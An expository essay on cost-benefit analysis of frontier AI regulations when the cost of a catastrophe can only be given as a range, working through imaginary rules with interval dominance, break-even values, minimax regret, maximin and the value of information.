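# Cost-benefit analysis of frontier AI rules when the value of catastrophe is a range

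## The cost-benefit test and the price of a catastrophe

Cost-benefit analysis is a method of judging a proposed rule by expressing its expected benefits and costs in money and comparing the totals. Governments have long applied it to air pollution, drinking water and road safety, and some now apply it to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The main benefit of a frontier AI rule is a lower chance of catastrophe, such as a pandemic from an engineered virus or the loss of human control over an AI system. Nobody has found a single defensible price for such an event, and economists can offer only a wide range. How much this uncertainty limits the analysis depends on whether officials want to know if a rule is worth having at all or which of several rules is best.

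### The official test

A regulatory impact assessment is a government document that compares the expected effects of a proposed rule with those of its alternatives, including no rule. Most rich democracies require one. The OECD's *Regulatory impact assessment*, a survey with data for 2024, counts 35 countries that require officials to assess effects on budgets and competition for at least some regulations, and 34 that require them to assess environmental effects. Countries' average scores are lowest for oversight and quality control (0.40 out of 1 for primary laws), so a required assessment may go unchecked.

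Executive Order 12866 requires US federal agencies to carry out a formal benefit-cost analysis of any regulation with an expected economic effect of $100 million or more, according to the Environmental Protection Agency's guidance page *Mortality Risk Valuation*. The order does not cover state legislatures that pass AI laws, and some federal statutes forbid the analysis, as the Clean Air Act does for air quality standards.

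For a rule against catastrophe, the test comes down to one line:

net benefit = (reduction in probability × loss if the catastrophe happens) − cost of the rule

Suppose a rule lowers the probability of a catastrophe by 1 in 1,000 and costs $2 billion. If the catastrophe would cost $5 trillion, the expected benefit is $5 billion and the net benefit is $3 billion. If the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the expected benefit is $1 billion and the net cost is $1 billion. The rule breaks even if the catastrophe would cost $2 trillion.

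A rule passes when its total benefits exceed its total costs. As EPA explains it, the people who gain could then in principle compensate the people who lose, but the test doesn't require them to, and the total doesn't show who gains and who loses. In *How to value a person's life* (2022), the philosopher John Broome points out that actually transferring money from gainers to losers would change market prices, so a rule can pass even when full compensation is impossible. He also cites an older result that a move from one situation to another can pass the test and so can the move back. Broome would abolish the traditional form of the method, but governments have kept it.

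Officials can avoid pricing a catastrophe by using cost-effectiveness analysis, which Phillips-Robins (2022) describes in *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*. They fix a target beforehand and look for the cheapest way to reach it. Someone still has to choose the target, however, and a stricter target costs more. Phillips-Robins also reported in 2022 that no public cost-benefit assessment had tried to calculate the value of regulating misaligned or hostile general AI.

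### From one statistical death to millions

Catastrophes kill people, so the loss in the formula needs a dollar value for deaths. The usual one is the value of a statistical life (VSL), the total people would pay for small risk reductions that add up to one expected death avoided. In EPA's example, each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to lower their own risk of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the VSL is $10 million. The VSL does not measure what people would pay to save a particular person from certain death.

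The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently sets the value of a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. EPA recommends $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, updated to the year of the analysis. That number comes from 26 studies, of which 21 examined how pay varies with job risk and five used surveys of people's preferences. Estimates have differed considerably over time. EPA's 1983 guidance gave a range from $0.7 million to $12.9 million in 2001 dollars, a factor of about 18.

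At $14.2 million per death, a million deaths come to $14.2 trillion, and the deaths of 8 billion people come to about $114 quadrillion, which is more than anyone could pay. Gilson (2026), reporting for Stanford's business school on the work of the economist Charles Jones, puts annual US output per head at about $86,000, so each life is valued at around 165 years of that output.

One objection is that the figure is based on small risks. EPA's own regulations typically lower a person's risk of death by at most 1 in 1,000 per year. *Averting Catastrophes that Kill*, an economics paper, calls the VSL a "local measure" for this reason and predicts that people would pay much more than the VSL to escape certain death or a high probability of death. Broome explains the mechanism in terms of the compensation someone would need for bearing a risk of death. As the risk grows, she becomes less likely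 to live to spend the money, so the compensation has to rise faster than the risk. Near certain death, no sum may be enough. But the amount she would *pay* to escape cannot exceed what she owns, and very few people own $14.2 million. At high risks, the compensation she would need can therefore far exceed the amount she would pay.

This objection is weaker than it may seem. If a catastrophe would kill everyone and a rule lowers its probability by 1 in 1,000, each person's own risk falls by 1 in 1,000, which is at the top of the range EPA deals with. The VSL becomes doubtful when the probability itself is large, say one in ten. Broome accepts the multiplication and holds that a million deaths are exactly a million times as bad as one. He objects to using money as the measure, because a dollar is worth less to someone near death and more to someone poor. The difference between rich and poor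 matters for any global catastrophe, because willingness to pay is lower in poor countries, so a world total depends on whose VSL the analyst applies.

A harder problem is that people who say what they would pay for a safer job assume that the rest of the world will carry on as usual, which it would not in a catastrophe. *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2019) estimated that people would give up 10% or more of annual consumption to avoid major pandemics. Part of that willingness came from the risk of economic contraction, which a count of deaths would miss. In his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026), the economist and minister Andrew Leigh says extinction differs from other catastrophes because no recovery follows, so the loss includes all later consumption and wellbeing.

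Whether to count that later wellbeing is an ethical question. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody, and people who never come to exist are not harmed. On the total view, every worthwhile life that extinction prevents is a loss. Discounting, which gives less weight to later benefits, can nearly eliminate the difference between the views. Leigh notes that at 5% a year, one life today outweighs 8 billion lives five hundred years from now, which few people would accept. With no discounting, the future outweighs everything else. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* argues that this reasoning goes too far for a democracy, because it would justify extreme sacrifices by the present generation. The paper instead bases its case for prevention on standard cost-benefit analysis.

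These omissions mostly push the price up without setting an upper limit, so the upper end of the range is much less certain than the lower end.

### What frontier AI rules require

Rules on frontier AI have become similar. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks up to June 2026, including California's S.B. 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. All nine include the same four duties: a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. Incident reporting is also common, while audits are disputed. The table lists the kind of cost each duty is likely to bring.

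| Duty | What the developer does | Cost in kind |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Writes and updates a plan for severe risks | Staff time, slower internal decisions |
| Disclosure | Publishes the plan, often with redactions | Some loss of commercial secrecy |
| Risk assessment | Looks for dangerous capabilities in a model | Expert labour, computing time, perhaps a later release |
| Risk mitigation | Builds measures to prevent or limit catastrophe | Engineering work, restrictions that also block harmless uses |
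| Third-party audit | Has outside experts evaluate the model or the company's practices | Fees, waiting time, outsiders' access to confidential systems |
| Incident reporting | Notifies authorities by a deadline | Staff time, legal exposure |

Illinois's S.B. 315 requires outside evaluation. California and New York dropped that requirement before their bills became law, and developers there only have to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. Few companies bear the direct costs. The California and New York laws cover developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million whose models took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, while the EU's heaviest requirements start at 10^25 operations.

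The American bills also set the threshold for a catastrophic event at 50 or 100 deaths, or $1 billion in damage. At a VSL of $14.2 million, 50 deaths come to $710 million and 100 deaths to $1.42 billion, so the death and damage thresholds are roughly consistent. But these are minimums, and a safety framework that lowers the chance of an event that kills 50 people may also lower the chance of one that kills millions. Almost all the difficulty of pricing comes from the larger event.

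The largest potential cost of a rule is delay, which a compliance budget leaves out. If a rule delays a useful model, patients, firms and researchers have to wait for its benefits. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal paper in favour of regulation, reports the opposing view of the law professor John McGinnis, who argues that AI regulation stands in the way of "extraordinary benefits" and that the case against regulating existential risk is overwhelming. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) makes a distinction that McGinnis's argument overlooks. Process rules, such as a duty to register a large model with the government, often have little downside, while rules that prevent a company from deploying a model need careful cost-benefit analysis. That seems right for most of the rules in the table. Publishing a safety plan does not delay a model's release, but a compulsory evaluation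 might if evaluators are scarce. If the delayed model would have saved lives, a higher VSL raises the cost of the rule as well as its benefit.

### Odds, effects and prices

People who doubt that anyone can do this arithmetic for AI often have different unknowns in mind. One is the probability of the catastrophe. Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, lists runaway AI among the cases of "deep uncertainty", in which analysts cannot quantify the odds with reasonable confidence because nothing like the event has happened before. He describes methods that do not require a single probability estimate. In one, the decision maker averages the best and worst expected results of each option, giving the worst more weight the more cautious she is.

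Phillips-Robins rejects the idea of deep uncertainty for practical policy. A pedestrian at a crossing must either walk or wait, and either choice implies a judgement about the traffic. Regulators are in the same position, since doing nothing is also a decision. The argument shows that every policy implies some view of the odds, but it gives officials no reason to put the probability at 1% rather than 5%. They need such a reason if others are to check their assessment.

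How far a particular rule lowers the probability of catastrophe can be uncertain even when the danger is well established. Gilson, reporting Jones's work, lists the size of the risk and the success of mitigation as distinct unknowns. The second is a serious unknown for frontier AI rules, because a duty to write a safety framework lowers the risk only as far as the framework changes what engineers do. CSIS cites the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index for 2025, in which only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. The reduction in probability is the initial risk multiplied by the share of it that the rule removes, so a rule that removes a tenth of the risk lowers the probability by 1 in 1,000 if the risk was 1 in 100, but by only 1 in 10,000 if it was 1 in 1,000.

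Even if officials knew both numbers exactly, they would still lack a price for the harm, for the same reasons that the VSL is hard to apply at large scale. They can defend an interval value, which is a lower and an upper bound with no figure between them singled out as correct. Years of incident reports and model tests could narrow the estimates of the odds and the effects, but they will not settle whether unborn people count.

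A catastrophe would cost the same under every rule being considered, so its price enters the calculation for each rule in the same way. Effectiveness has to be estimated separately for each rule, so the analyst may overrate one and underrate another.

### When an assessment cannot discriminate

When a cost-benefit assessment uses a range for the price of a catastrophe, a rule may show a net benefit at the upper bound and a net loss at the lower. The assessment then cannot support a choice between that rule and no rule.

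The cost-benefit test may also fail to rank the options. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026), a paper on decisions where the probabilities are ranges, notes that the options have no unique ranking once each one's expected net benefit is an interval. Two rules may both be better than no rule at every price of catastrophe in the range, while which of the two is better depends on the price.

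An assessment fails most completely when it cannot exclude any option, including having no rule. This happens when no option has an alternative with a higher net benefit at every value in the range, so officials learn nothing about what to avoid. Saying that no option can be excluded is a much stronger claim than saying that the sign of the net benefit is unknown. The same paper describes two tests that screen out inferior options without forcing a single choice. Interval dominance removes an option if its highest net benefit is below another's lowest. Maximality removes an option if some other option has a higher net benefit at every admissible value, with the same value applied to both.

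The second test can eliminate more rules than the first, and it often will when the same price of catastrophe applies to all of them. If two rules cost the same but one lowers the probability of catastrophe more, that rule is better at every price above zero, and officials can drop the other. This is true even if the rules' intervals overlap almost entirely and nobody can say whether either rule is better than none.

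## A worked comparison of three rules

Suppose a government is considering three rules on frontier AI and can also adopt none of them. All the numbers here are imaginary. A catastrophe would cost between $1 trillion and $100 trillion, and officials cannot defend a narrower range. Rule A costs $0.5 billion and lowers the probability of the catastrophe by 1 in 10,000. Rule B costs $2 billion and lowers it by 3 in 10,000. Rule C costs $3 billion and lowers it by 2.5 in 10,000. Officials know the rules' costs and effects exactly, so the only unknown is the cost of the catastrophe.

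If that price is $1 trillion, Rule A has an expected benefit of $0.1 billion, which is $0.4 billion less than it costs. If the price is $100 trillion, the expected benefit is $10 billion and the net benefit is $9.5 billion. The same arithmetic gives the other rows of the table.

| Option | Cost ($bn) | Cut in probability | Net benefit at $1 trillion ($bn) | Net benefit at $100 trillion ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
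| No rule | 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| Rule A | 0.5 | 1 in 10,000 | −0.4 | 9.5 |
| Rule B | 2 | 3 in 10,000 | −1.7 | 28 |
| Rule C | 3 | 2.5 in 10,000 | −2.75 | 22 |

The net benefit of all three rules is negative at the bottom of the range and positive at the top, so the range does not determine the sign for any of them.

### Comparing rules at the same price

The three intervals overlap, and all of them contain zero. Interval dominance therefore excludes none of the four options, because no option's lowest net benefit exceeds another's highest. An official who stopped here would report that the assessment cannot rank any option above another.

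That report would be wrong about Rule C. To set B's worst result against C's best, the official has to price the catastrophe at $1 trillion for B and at $100 trillion for C, and nobody believes both. The price is a shared value, the same for every option. If L is the loss in trillions of dollars, the difference between the two rules in billions is:

net benefit of B − net benefit of C = (0.3L − 2) − (0.25L − 3) = 0.05L + 1

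B is ahead of C by $1.05 billion at the bottom of the range and by $6 billion at the top. It is better at every value in the range, so officials can drop C without learning more about the price of catastrophe. Subtracting C's whole interval from B's would have given a difference anywhere from −$23.7 billion to $30.75 billion.

Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, gives the general result behind this. He keeps most of the usual axioms of rational choice but drops completeness, the requirement that a person can rank every pair of options. Under his axioms, the ranking of two options depends only on the difference between them, so outcomes they share don't affect it. An analyst should therefore calculate the range of the difference at each price instead of comparing the options' separate ranges.

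Calculating each option's range separately can hide the fact that one option is always better than another. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares six bets on a coin that comes up heads with a probability between 28% and 70%. One bet pays 4 on heads and nothing on tails. Another pays 4.1 on heads and loses 0.3 on tails. Their expected payoffs run from 1.12 to 2.80 and from 0.93 to 2.78. These ranges overlap almost completely, but the first bet is better at every probability between 28% and 70%. Interval dominance removes one of the six bets, while comparing them at equal probabilities removes two. The AI example has an uncertain price instead of an uncertain probability, but expected value multiplies the two, and Nau notes that the mathematics is the same with their roles reversed.

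Troffaes also proves that interval dominance never removes an option that the comparison at equal probabilities would keep. For n options, interval dominance requires computing only 2n bounds instead of n² − n differences, so he suggests it as a quick first screen for large problems. With four options it takes 8 calculations instead of 12, a saving too small to justify skipping the comparison at equal probabilities.

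Some people may choose this way. Echenique, Miyashita and colleagues (2022), in *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning*, model a person who prefers one option to another only if its worst expected result beats the other's best. This person knows the range of results each option can have but does not trace how the results depend on circumstances. The main axiom holds that if she cannot rank either of two options against the same sure outcome, she cannot rank the two against each other. In the AI example, having no rule is a sure zero. She cannot rank B or C against it, so she must leave B and C unranked. This is the step from an unknown sign to an unknown ranking. The axiom may describe how people go wrong in auctions and elections, where people in experiments often miss an option that is better in every circumstance. It is a poor guide for officials, who can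 put the same price into every row of a spreadsheet.

The shortcut does work, however, when one of the options is a sure outcome. Echenique and colleagues show that their test then agrees with the comparison at equal probabilities, because the sure outcome is the same in every circumstance. Officials can therefore tell from a rule's own interval whether it is certain to beat no rule, but they cannot rank two rules from their intervals.

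### Break-even values

Once C is gone, the remaining choice depends on the price, and officials can work out where it changes. If a rule costs k and lowers the probability by q, its net benefit at loss L is qL − k. This is zero at the break-even value:

L* = k ÷ q

Rule A breaks even at $5 trillion ($0.5 billion × 10,000), Rule B at about $6.7 trillion and Rule C at $12 trillion. Health economists calculate net benefit in the same way. In *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, a treatment's net benefit is the health it produces times a price per unit of health, minus its cost. In that paper's example, the price is £20,000 per year of life in full health and the effects are uncertain, whereas here the effects are known and the price is uncertain.

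A rule's own break-even value shows when it beats no rule. To compare two rules, officials need the price at which their net benefits are equal. For rules i and j, that means q(i)L − k(i) = q(j)L − k(j), which gives the incremental break-even value:

L*(i, j) = (k(j) − k(i)) ÷ (q(j) − q(i))

Two rules have equal net benefit when the value placed on avoiding a catastrophe equals the extra cost of the more effective rule divided by the extra reduction in probability. Rule B costs $1.5 billion more than Rule A and lowers the probability by a further 2 in 10,000, so their net benefits are equal at $7.5 trillion. Having no rule is best below $5 trillion, Rule A is best from $5 trillion to $7.5 trillion, and Rule B is best above that.

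If a catastrophe is valued at between $6.7 trillion and $7.5 trillion, B passes the cost-benefit test but is still the wrong choice. At $7 trillion, for example, B has a net benefit of $0.1 billion, while A's is $0.2 billion. An assessment that compares a single proposed rule with no rule would not show this.

The formula gives an incremental break-even value of −$20 trillion for B and C, because B costs $1 billion less than C and lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.5 in 10,000 more. B is better at any price above that, which includes every price a catastrophe could have.

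Officials therefore need much less than an exact price. Suppose they can agree that the catastrophe would cost at least $10 trillion. A's net benefit then runs from $0.5 billion to $9.5 billion and B's from $1 billion to $28 billion. These intervals still overlap over nearly all of A's range, but B is ahead at every price, by $0.5 billion at the lowest and $18.5 billion at the highest. A floor of $7.5 trillion would be enough to make B at least as good as every alternative throughout the remaining range. Interval dominance would require a floor above $38.3 trillion to place B above A, and above $80 trillion to place B above C.

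The floor needs its own defence, since it now largely determines which options are discarded. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, point out that an analyst wrongly discards options if the range of possibilities is too narrow and wrongly keeps them if it is too wide. An official who raises the floor from $1 trillion to $10 trillion discards both A and the option of no rule. But to justify discarding them, she only has to argue that the price is above $7.5 trillion, which is much easier to support or attack than a single figure.

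### What an undecided pair means

With the original range of $1 trillion to $100 trillion, the four options form six pairs, and only B and C stay in the same order throughout the range. The other five pairs are undecided because their order changes somewhere within it. The standard theory of rational choice excludes undecided pairs because it assumes completeness. Nau gives three reasons to drop that assumption: an analyst may know only part of a person's preferences, the person may be unable to make fine distinctions, or many decision makers may disagree. At least the last reason applies to a government that prices a catastrophe on behalf of its citizens.

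When the value is uncertain but the probabilities are not, economists replace the single utility function (a numerical scale of how good each outcome is) with a set of them. One option ranks above another only if it does so under every function in the set. In the AI example, each price from $1 trillion to $100 trillion corresponds to one function. *Revealed Convex Preference* (2026) treats the functions as plausible candidates for the chooser's preferences and the resulting partial ranking as the preferences she is confident about. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) applies the same model to a social planner, who reserves judgement about two options when two of her functions rank them differently. On either reading, an official can be confident that B is better than C but have no view on whether B is better than A. A range can also represent incommensurability, where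 there is no exact exchange rate between the harm and money.

Some evidence suggests that such gaps are real and not just a lack of effort. Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, review an experiment about a polluted beach. One programme would clean it completely for $750,000 a year, and another would clean it partly for $250,000. When researchers asked 104 people to choose, 48% took the complete clean-up. When they asked another 170 people to name the figure at which two programmes would be equally good, only 12% gave answers that implied a preference for the complete clean-up. If people's trade-off between a cleaner beach and money depends this much on how the question is asked, a survey on the price of a catastrophe is unlikely to produce a single figure.

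The government still has to choose when neither of two options is better at every price. The economist Truman Bewley proposed that a decision maker should leave the status quo only for an option that is better under every probability distribution she considers plausible. Echenique and colleagues describe this as a conservative principle. Applied to prices, it would keep a government without an AI rule from adopting A or B, since both lose money at $1 trillion. But a government that had already adopted B would keep it, since no alternative is better at every price. Two governments with the same evidence and the same range would then have different laws because of their histories. Keeping the status quo may be a reasonable way to avoid constant changes of law, but it doesn't show which law is better.

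A stricter screen removes an option unless it is the best one at some price in the range. Decision theorists call the surviving options E-admissible. Having no rule, rule A and rule B all survive, so the stricter screen changes nothing for these three. It would matter if there were a fourth rule, D, that cost $1.5 billion and lowered the probability by 2 in 10,000. D is better than no rule above $7.5 trillion, better than A above $10 trillion and better than B below $5 trillion, so none of these options beats it at every price. But D is never the best option, because a coin toss between A and B would have the same expected effect at an expected cost of $1.25 billion, which beats D by $0.25 billion at any price. Troffaes makes the same point with an example of six bets, in which a lottery between two bets beats a third throughout the range, though no single bet does. Governments rarely choose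 legislation at random, but they can sometimes approximate a mixture by applying different rules to different groups of companies.

### When effectiveness varies as well

So far B's advantage over C has depended on exact knowledge of what each rule achieves. Officials would not have that knowledge. Suppose that B lowers the probability by between 2.5 and 3.5 in 10,000, and C by between 2 and 3 in 10,000, and that either can be at the top of its range while the other is at the bottom. If q(B) and q(C) are the reductions in parts per 10,000, the difference in billions of dollars becomes:

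net benefit of B − net benefit of C = 0.1 × L × (q(B) − q(C)) + 1

If B reduces the risk of catastrophe by only 2.5 in 10,000 and C reduces it by 3, C is better at any price of catastrophe above $20 trillion, and better by $4 billion at $100 trillion. If B achieves 3.5 and C only 2, B is better by $16 billion at $100 trillion. The choice between B and C therefore depends on which estimates of their effectiveness are right. At $100 trillion, an extra risk reduction of only 1 in 100,000 from C would offset B's lower cost.

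An error can have this effect only if it is specific to one rule. Suppose the initial probability of catastrophe is 1 in 100, and B removes 3% of it and C removes 2.5%, which gives the reductions in the original example. If the initial probability is instead 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 20, both reductions shrink or grow by the same factor, and B remains cheaper and more effective. The initial probability, like the price, is then the same for both rules. Two experts whose estimates of that probability differ by a factor of 50 can therefore agree that B is better than C, provided they agree on what share of it each rule would remove.

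Their disagreement still matters for the choice between A, B and no rule. That choice depends on the expected loss without any rule, which is the initial probability multiplied by the loss. If A removes 1% of the risk, it breaks even when the expected loss is $50 billion, and B overtakes it at $75 billion. An expert who puts the initial probability at 1 in 1,000 would have to value the loss at $75 trillion before B became the best option.

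Nau distinguishes models in which only the probabilities or only the values are imprecise from models in which both are. The simplest model in which both are imprecise pairs every probability in one set with every value in another, as the example does when B and C vary independently. He notes that this pairing has no compelling basis in axioms but arises naturally when people assess probabilities and values separately, as they often do. For AI rules, unrestricted pairing probably exaggerates the uncertainty. If B and C depend on the same safety tests, a flaw in the tests would weaken both, so it may be unrealistic for B to do badly while C does well. An analyst who lets the two vary independently should therefore be able to describe a situation in which one rule fails and the other does not.

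### Decision rules that force a choice

A screen can leave several options, but a government can adopt only one. Decision theorists have proposed several methods that always produce an answer. If we again assume that effectiveness is known exactly, and exclude C, these methods lead to different choices among A, B and no rule.

An option's regret at a given price is the amount by which it falls short of the best option at that price. Minimax regret picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. If the government adopts no rule and the price is $100 trillion, it forgoes the $28 billion that B would have gained. If it adopts A, its largest regret is $18.5 billion, also at $100 trillion. If it adopts B, its largest regret is the $1.7 billion it would waste at $1 trillion. Minimax regret therefore picks B.

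Economists have applied this rule to a range of discount rates, which depend partly on an ethical judgment about how much the welfare of future generations counts. In *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting*, DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad (2022) combined six climate models with seven discount rates from 1% to 7% a year and compared 43 policies across the 42 combinations. The policy with the smallest maximum regret corresponded to a relatively low rate of 2%, and it kept warming below 2°C for most of the weights they gave to costs and damages.

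The choice under minimax regret can depend heavily on the top of the range. Minimax regret would favour no rule if the catastrophe could cost at most $8 trillion, A if the maximum were between $8 trillion and $16 trillion, and B if it were above $16 trillion. This sensitivity matters less in the example because every maximum above $16 trillion gives the same result, even if nobody can defend a particular one. It would matter more for a rule that passed only because the range included its last few trillion dollars.

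A more serious problem is that adding an option nobody would choose can change which option minimax regret picks. Suppose officials add a proposal to repeal some existing safety duties, which would save $17.2 billion and raise the probability of catastrophe by 2 in 10,000. At $1 trillion the repeal has a net benefit of $17 billion, so B's regret there rises to $18.7 billion. A's largest regret is still $18.5 billion, so minimax regret now picks A. The repeal comes last, with a largest regret of $30.8 billion. There is also no longer any price at which A is best, since the repeal is better than A below $59 trillion and B is better than A above $7.5 trillion.

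*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) proves more generally that if an option is best in one scenario, adding another option with suitably chosen costs can make the original one the minimax-regret choice. Removing an option can have a similar effect. In an example from *Choice Structures in Games* (2023), a player is indifferent between three actions but prefers one of the remaining two when the third becomes unavailable. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) calls the failure well known. A defender of minimax regret could reply that a new option does change what the government forgoes. But the agency that proposes a rule usually also draws up the list of alternatives for the official assessment, so it could influence the result by choosing what to include.

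Maximin avoids this problem because it ranks each option only by its own worst result and picks the one whose worst result is best. But its answer depends on how the analyst sets out the accounts. Applied to net benefits, maximin compares 0 for no rule with −$0.4 billion for A and −$1.7 billion for B, and picks having no rule. An equally natural account would total people's losses, which are the expected loss from the catastrophe plus the cost of the rule. With an initial probability of 1 in 100, the three options compare as follows.

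| Option | Lowest net benefit ($bn) | Largest regret ($bn) | Largest total expected loss ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | 28 | 1,000 |
| Rule A | −0.4 | 18.5 | 990.5 |
| Rule B | −1.7 | 1.7 | 972 |

Maximin picks B when applied to total losses, even though the rules and the catastrophe are the same. The net benefit of a rule is the expected loss without any rule minus the total loss with it. The expected loss without any rule ranges from $10 billion at the lowest price to $1,000 billion at the highest, and this variation gives the two measures different worst cases. Net benefits are worst at the lowest price, where the rule is a waste of money, while total losses are worst at the highest price, where the rule does the most good.

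The axioms behind maximin allow for this. *Analyzing Games with Ambiguous Player Types using the MINthenMAX Decision Model* (2016) lists conditions that only maximin satisfies when there are at least three possible states of the world. Under one of them, the ranking of two actions stays the same when each is mixed in the same proportion with a payoff that is constant across states. The expected loss without any rule varies between states, so this condition does not cover it. Minimax regret avoids the problem. DeCanio and colleagues define regret as a difference in total cost within a single state, so any loss common to all the options cancels out.

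Officials who want to be cautious should be wary of applying maximin to net benefits. Having no rule always has a net benefit of zero, so a rule can do better only if its benefits exceed its costs at the lowest value in the range for a catastrophe. Choosing this way is cautious about spending money, which is a legitimate concern but rarely what people mean by caution about catastrophes.

An official who compares midpoints is in effect choosing a single price, although the method looks more neutral than either of these rules. The midpoint of A's interval is $4.55 billion and that of B's is $13.15 billion, which favours B. These are the net benefits at a price of $50.5 trillion, halfway along the range. The result also depends on the scale, since the midpoint of $1 trillion to $100 trillion is only $10 trillion on a logarithmic scale. B wins at that price too, but if the range ended at $40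 trillion, the ordinary midpoint would be $20.5 trillion and favour B, while the logarithmic midpoint would be about $6.3 trillion and favour A. DeCanio and colleagues make a related complaint about climate research, where a simple average of several models gives each equal weight without a compelling reason.

Weighted endpoints let the official decide how pessimistic to be, as in Farber's averaging of the best and worst expected results. If an official gives the lower end of each interval a weight of w and the upper end the rest, B wins as long as w is below about 93.4%. This weight, too, is equivalent to a price for the catastrophe, equal to 100 − 99w trillion dollars, or about $7.5 trillion at that threshold. (The equivalence holds only if every option does better as the price rises. The repeal does worse, so its weight of w would fall on the high price instead of the low one.) *An Interval-Valued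 Utility Theory for Decision Making with Dempster-Shafer Belief Functions* (Denœux and Shenoy, 2019) allows the degree of pessimism itself to be an interval, so it ranks only some pairs of options. If an official's weight could lie anywhere between 90% and 96%, the equivalent prices would run from about $5 trillion to $10.9 trillion, and the order of A and B would again be undecided.

Dominitz and Manski offer a way to give some prices less influence without assigning them probabilities. They give each possible state a degree of membership between 0 and 1, which measures how fully it belongs in the range, and the degrees need not add up to 1. They then ask that raising a state's degree never count against the option that is best in that state, and that a state with a degree of zero have no influence. Minimax regret passes both tests when the analyst multiplies regrets by these degrees, but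 maximin often fails one. In the example, suppose prices below $10 trillion get a degree of zero and all others get a degree of 1. Multiplying B's loss at $1 trillion by zero gives zero, which is now B's lowest score because its other scores are all positive. The same happens to A, so both rules tie with having no rule, although B is better than both alternatives at every price that still counts.

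Officials can use weighted regret to check how much the highest prices affect the choice. If prices up to $10 trillion get full weight, B remains the choice until the weight on all higher prices falls below about 9%, so choosing A requires treating those prices as barely possible.

### What better information would be worth

Before choosing, the government could pay for research into the price. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* shows that the value of this research depends on how the government decides. If it uses minimax regret, it would pay up to $1.7 billion to learn the exact price, since that is B's largest regret and knowing the price would reduce it to zero. If it uses maximin, it would pay nothing, because the price might turn out to be the worst one, which it has already prepared for. This holds whether it applies maximin to net benefits or to total losses.

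An official with a probability distribution over the price would pay between nothing and about $1.59 billion to learn what it is. She would pay the most if she put a 93.4% probability on $1 trillion and the rest on $100 trillion, because her average price would then be $7.5 trillion, where A and B tie. Minimax regret gives $1.7 billion, which is outside this range, and the paper proves that the same can happen with maximin. In its medical example, perfect information is worth between £84 and £514 per patient, depending on which of the distributions allowed by the evidence is used. Research that costs £50 per patient is worthwhile under all of them and research that costs £800 under none, while at £250 it depends on the distribution.

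The largest regret exceeds $1.59 billion because the government has to adopt one rule outright. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) gives a case in which two options each have a largest regret of 10,000, but choosing between them with equal probability reduces it to 5,000. In the AI example, a lottery that selects B about 91% of the time and A otherwise would lower the largest regret only slightly, from $1.7 billion to $1.59 billion.

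Free information can do harm if officials are not allowed to ignore it. The paper constructs a case in which a maximin user who ignores a signal is guaranteed an expected result of at least zero. If she must choose a different action for each signal, the guarantee falls to −½. A law that forced a regulator to switch between two rules based on a single study could have this effect.

Research into how well the rules work may be worth more than research into the price. With the wider ranges for B and C, minimax regret still picks B, but its largest regret rises to $4 billion, which occurs if the price is $100 trillion and C turns out to work better. Learning the price alone would not lower that figure, since the price could turn out to be $100 trillion. Learning how well both rules work would let the government switch to C if C is sufficiently better. That would reduce the largest regret to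 about $2.7 billion, even with the same price range, so the government should be willing to pay about $1.3 billion for tests of the rules and nothing for a better estimate of the price alone.

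## When the harm has no exact exchange rate with money

Part of the worked example's range, from $1 trillion to $100 trillion, comes from ignorance. Officials do not know how many people a catastrophe would kill or how long economies would take to recover, and better evidence could narrow the range. But even someone who knew all this might be unable to say what financial loss is exactly as bad as a million deaths, because there may be no exact rate between the two. In that case, no study could find the exact price of a catastrophe, and the $1.7 billion that a government using minimax regret would pay to learn it would be wasted.

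Where there is no exact rate, two options can be incommensurable, meaning neither is better and they are not exactly equal. The main argument for this possibility starts with a very small change to one option.

### The small-improvement argument

Rule B costs $1.5 billion more than Rule A and lowers the probability of catastrophe further. Suppose an official has thought hard about whether the extra protection is worth the money, and neither rule seems better to her. She might conclude that they are equally good. The small-improvement argument is meant to show that they are not. *Effectiveness analysis and value incommensurability* (Herlitz, 2025) applies this argument to health care.

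1. Neither A nor B is better than the other.
2. Someone finds a way to run B for $1 million less. The cheaper version is better than B, since nothing else about it has changed.
3. If A and B were equally good, anything better than B would also be better than A.
4. The cheaper version of B is not better than A. The official could not decide whether the protection was worth $1.5 billion, and she still cannot decide at $1.499 billion.
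5. Therefore A and B are not equally good.

Health planners face the same pattern. Unless saving a life outweighs curing any number of headaches, curing some number of headaches is neither better nor worse than saving a life. Herlitz points out that it is hard to believe that adding one dollar to those cures would make them better than saving the life.

The argument's weak point is that the official knows only how the rules seem to her. One may be slightly better without her being able to tell. The argument is more convincing if she already has all the facts about both rules, because then it is unclear what else she could learn.

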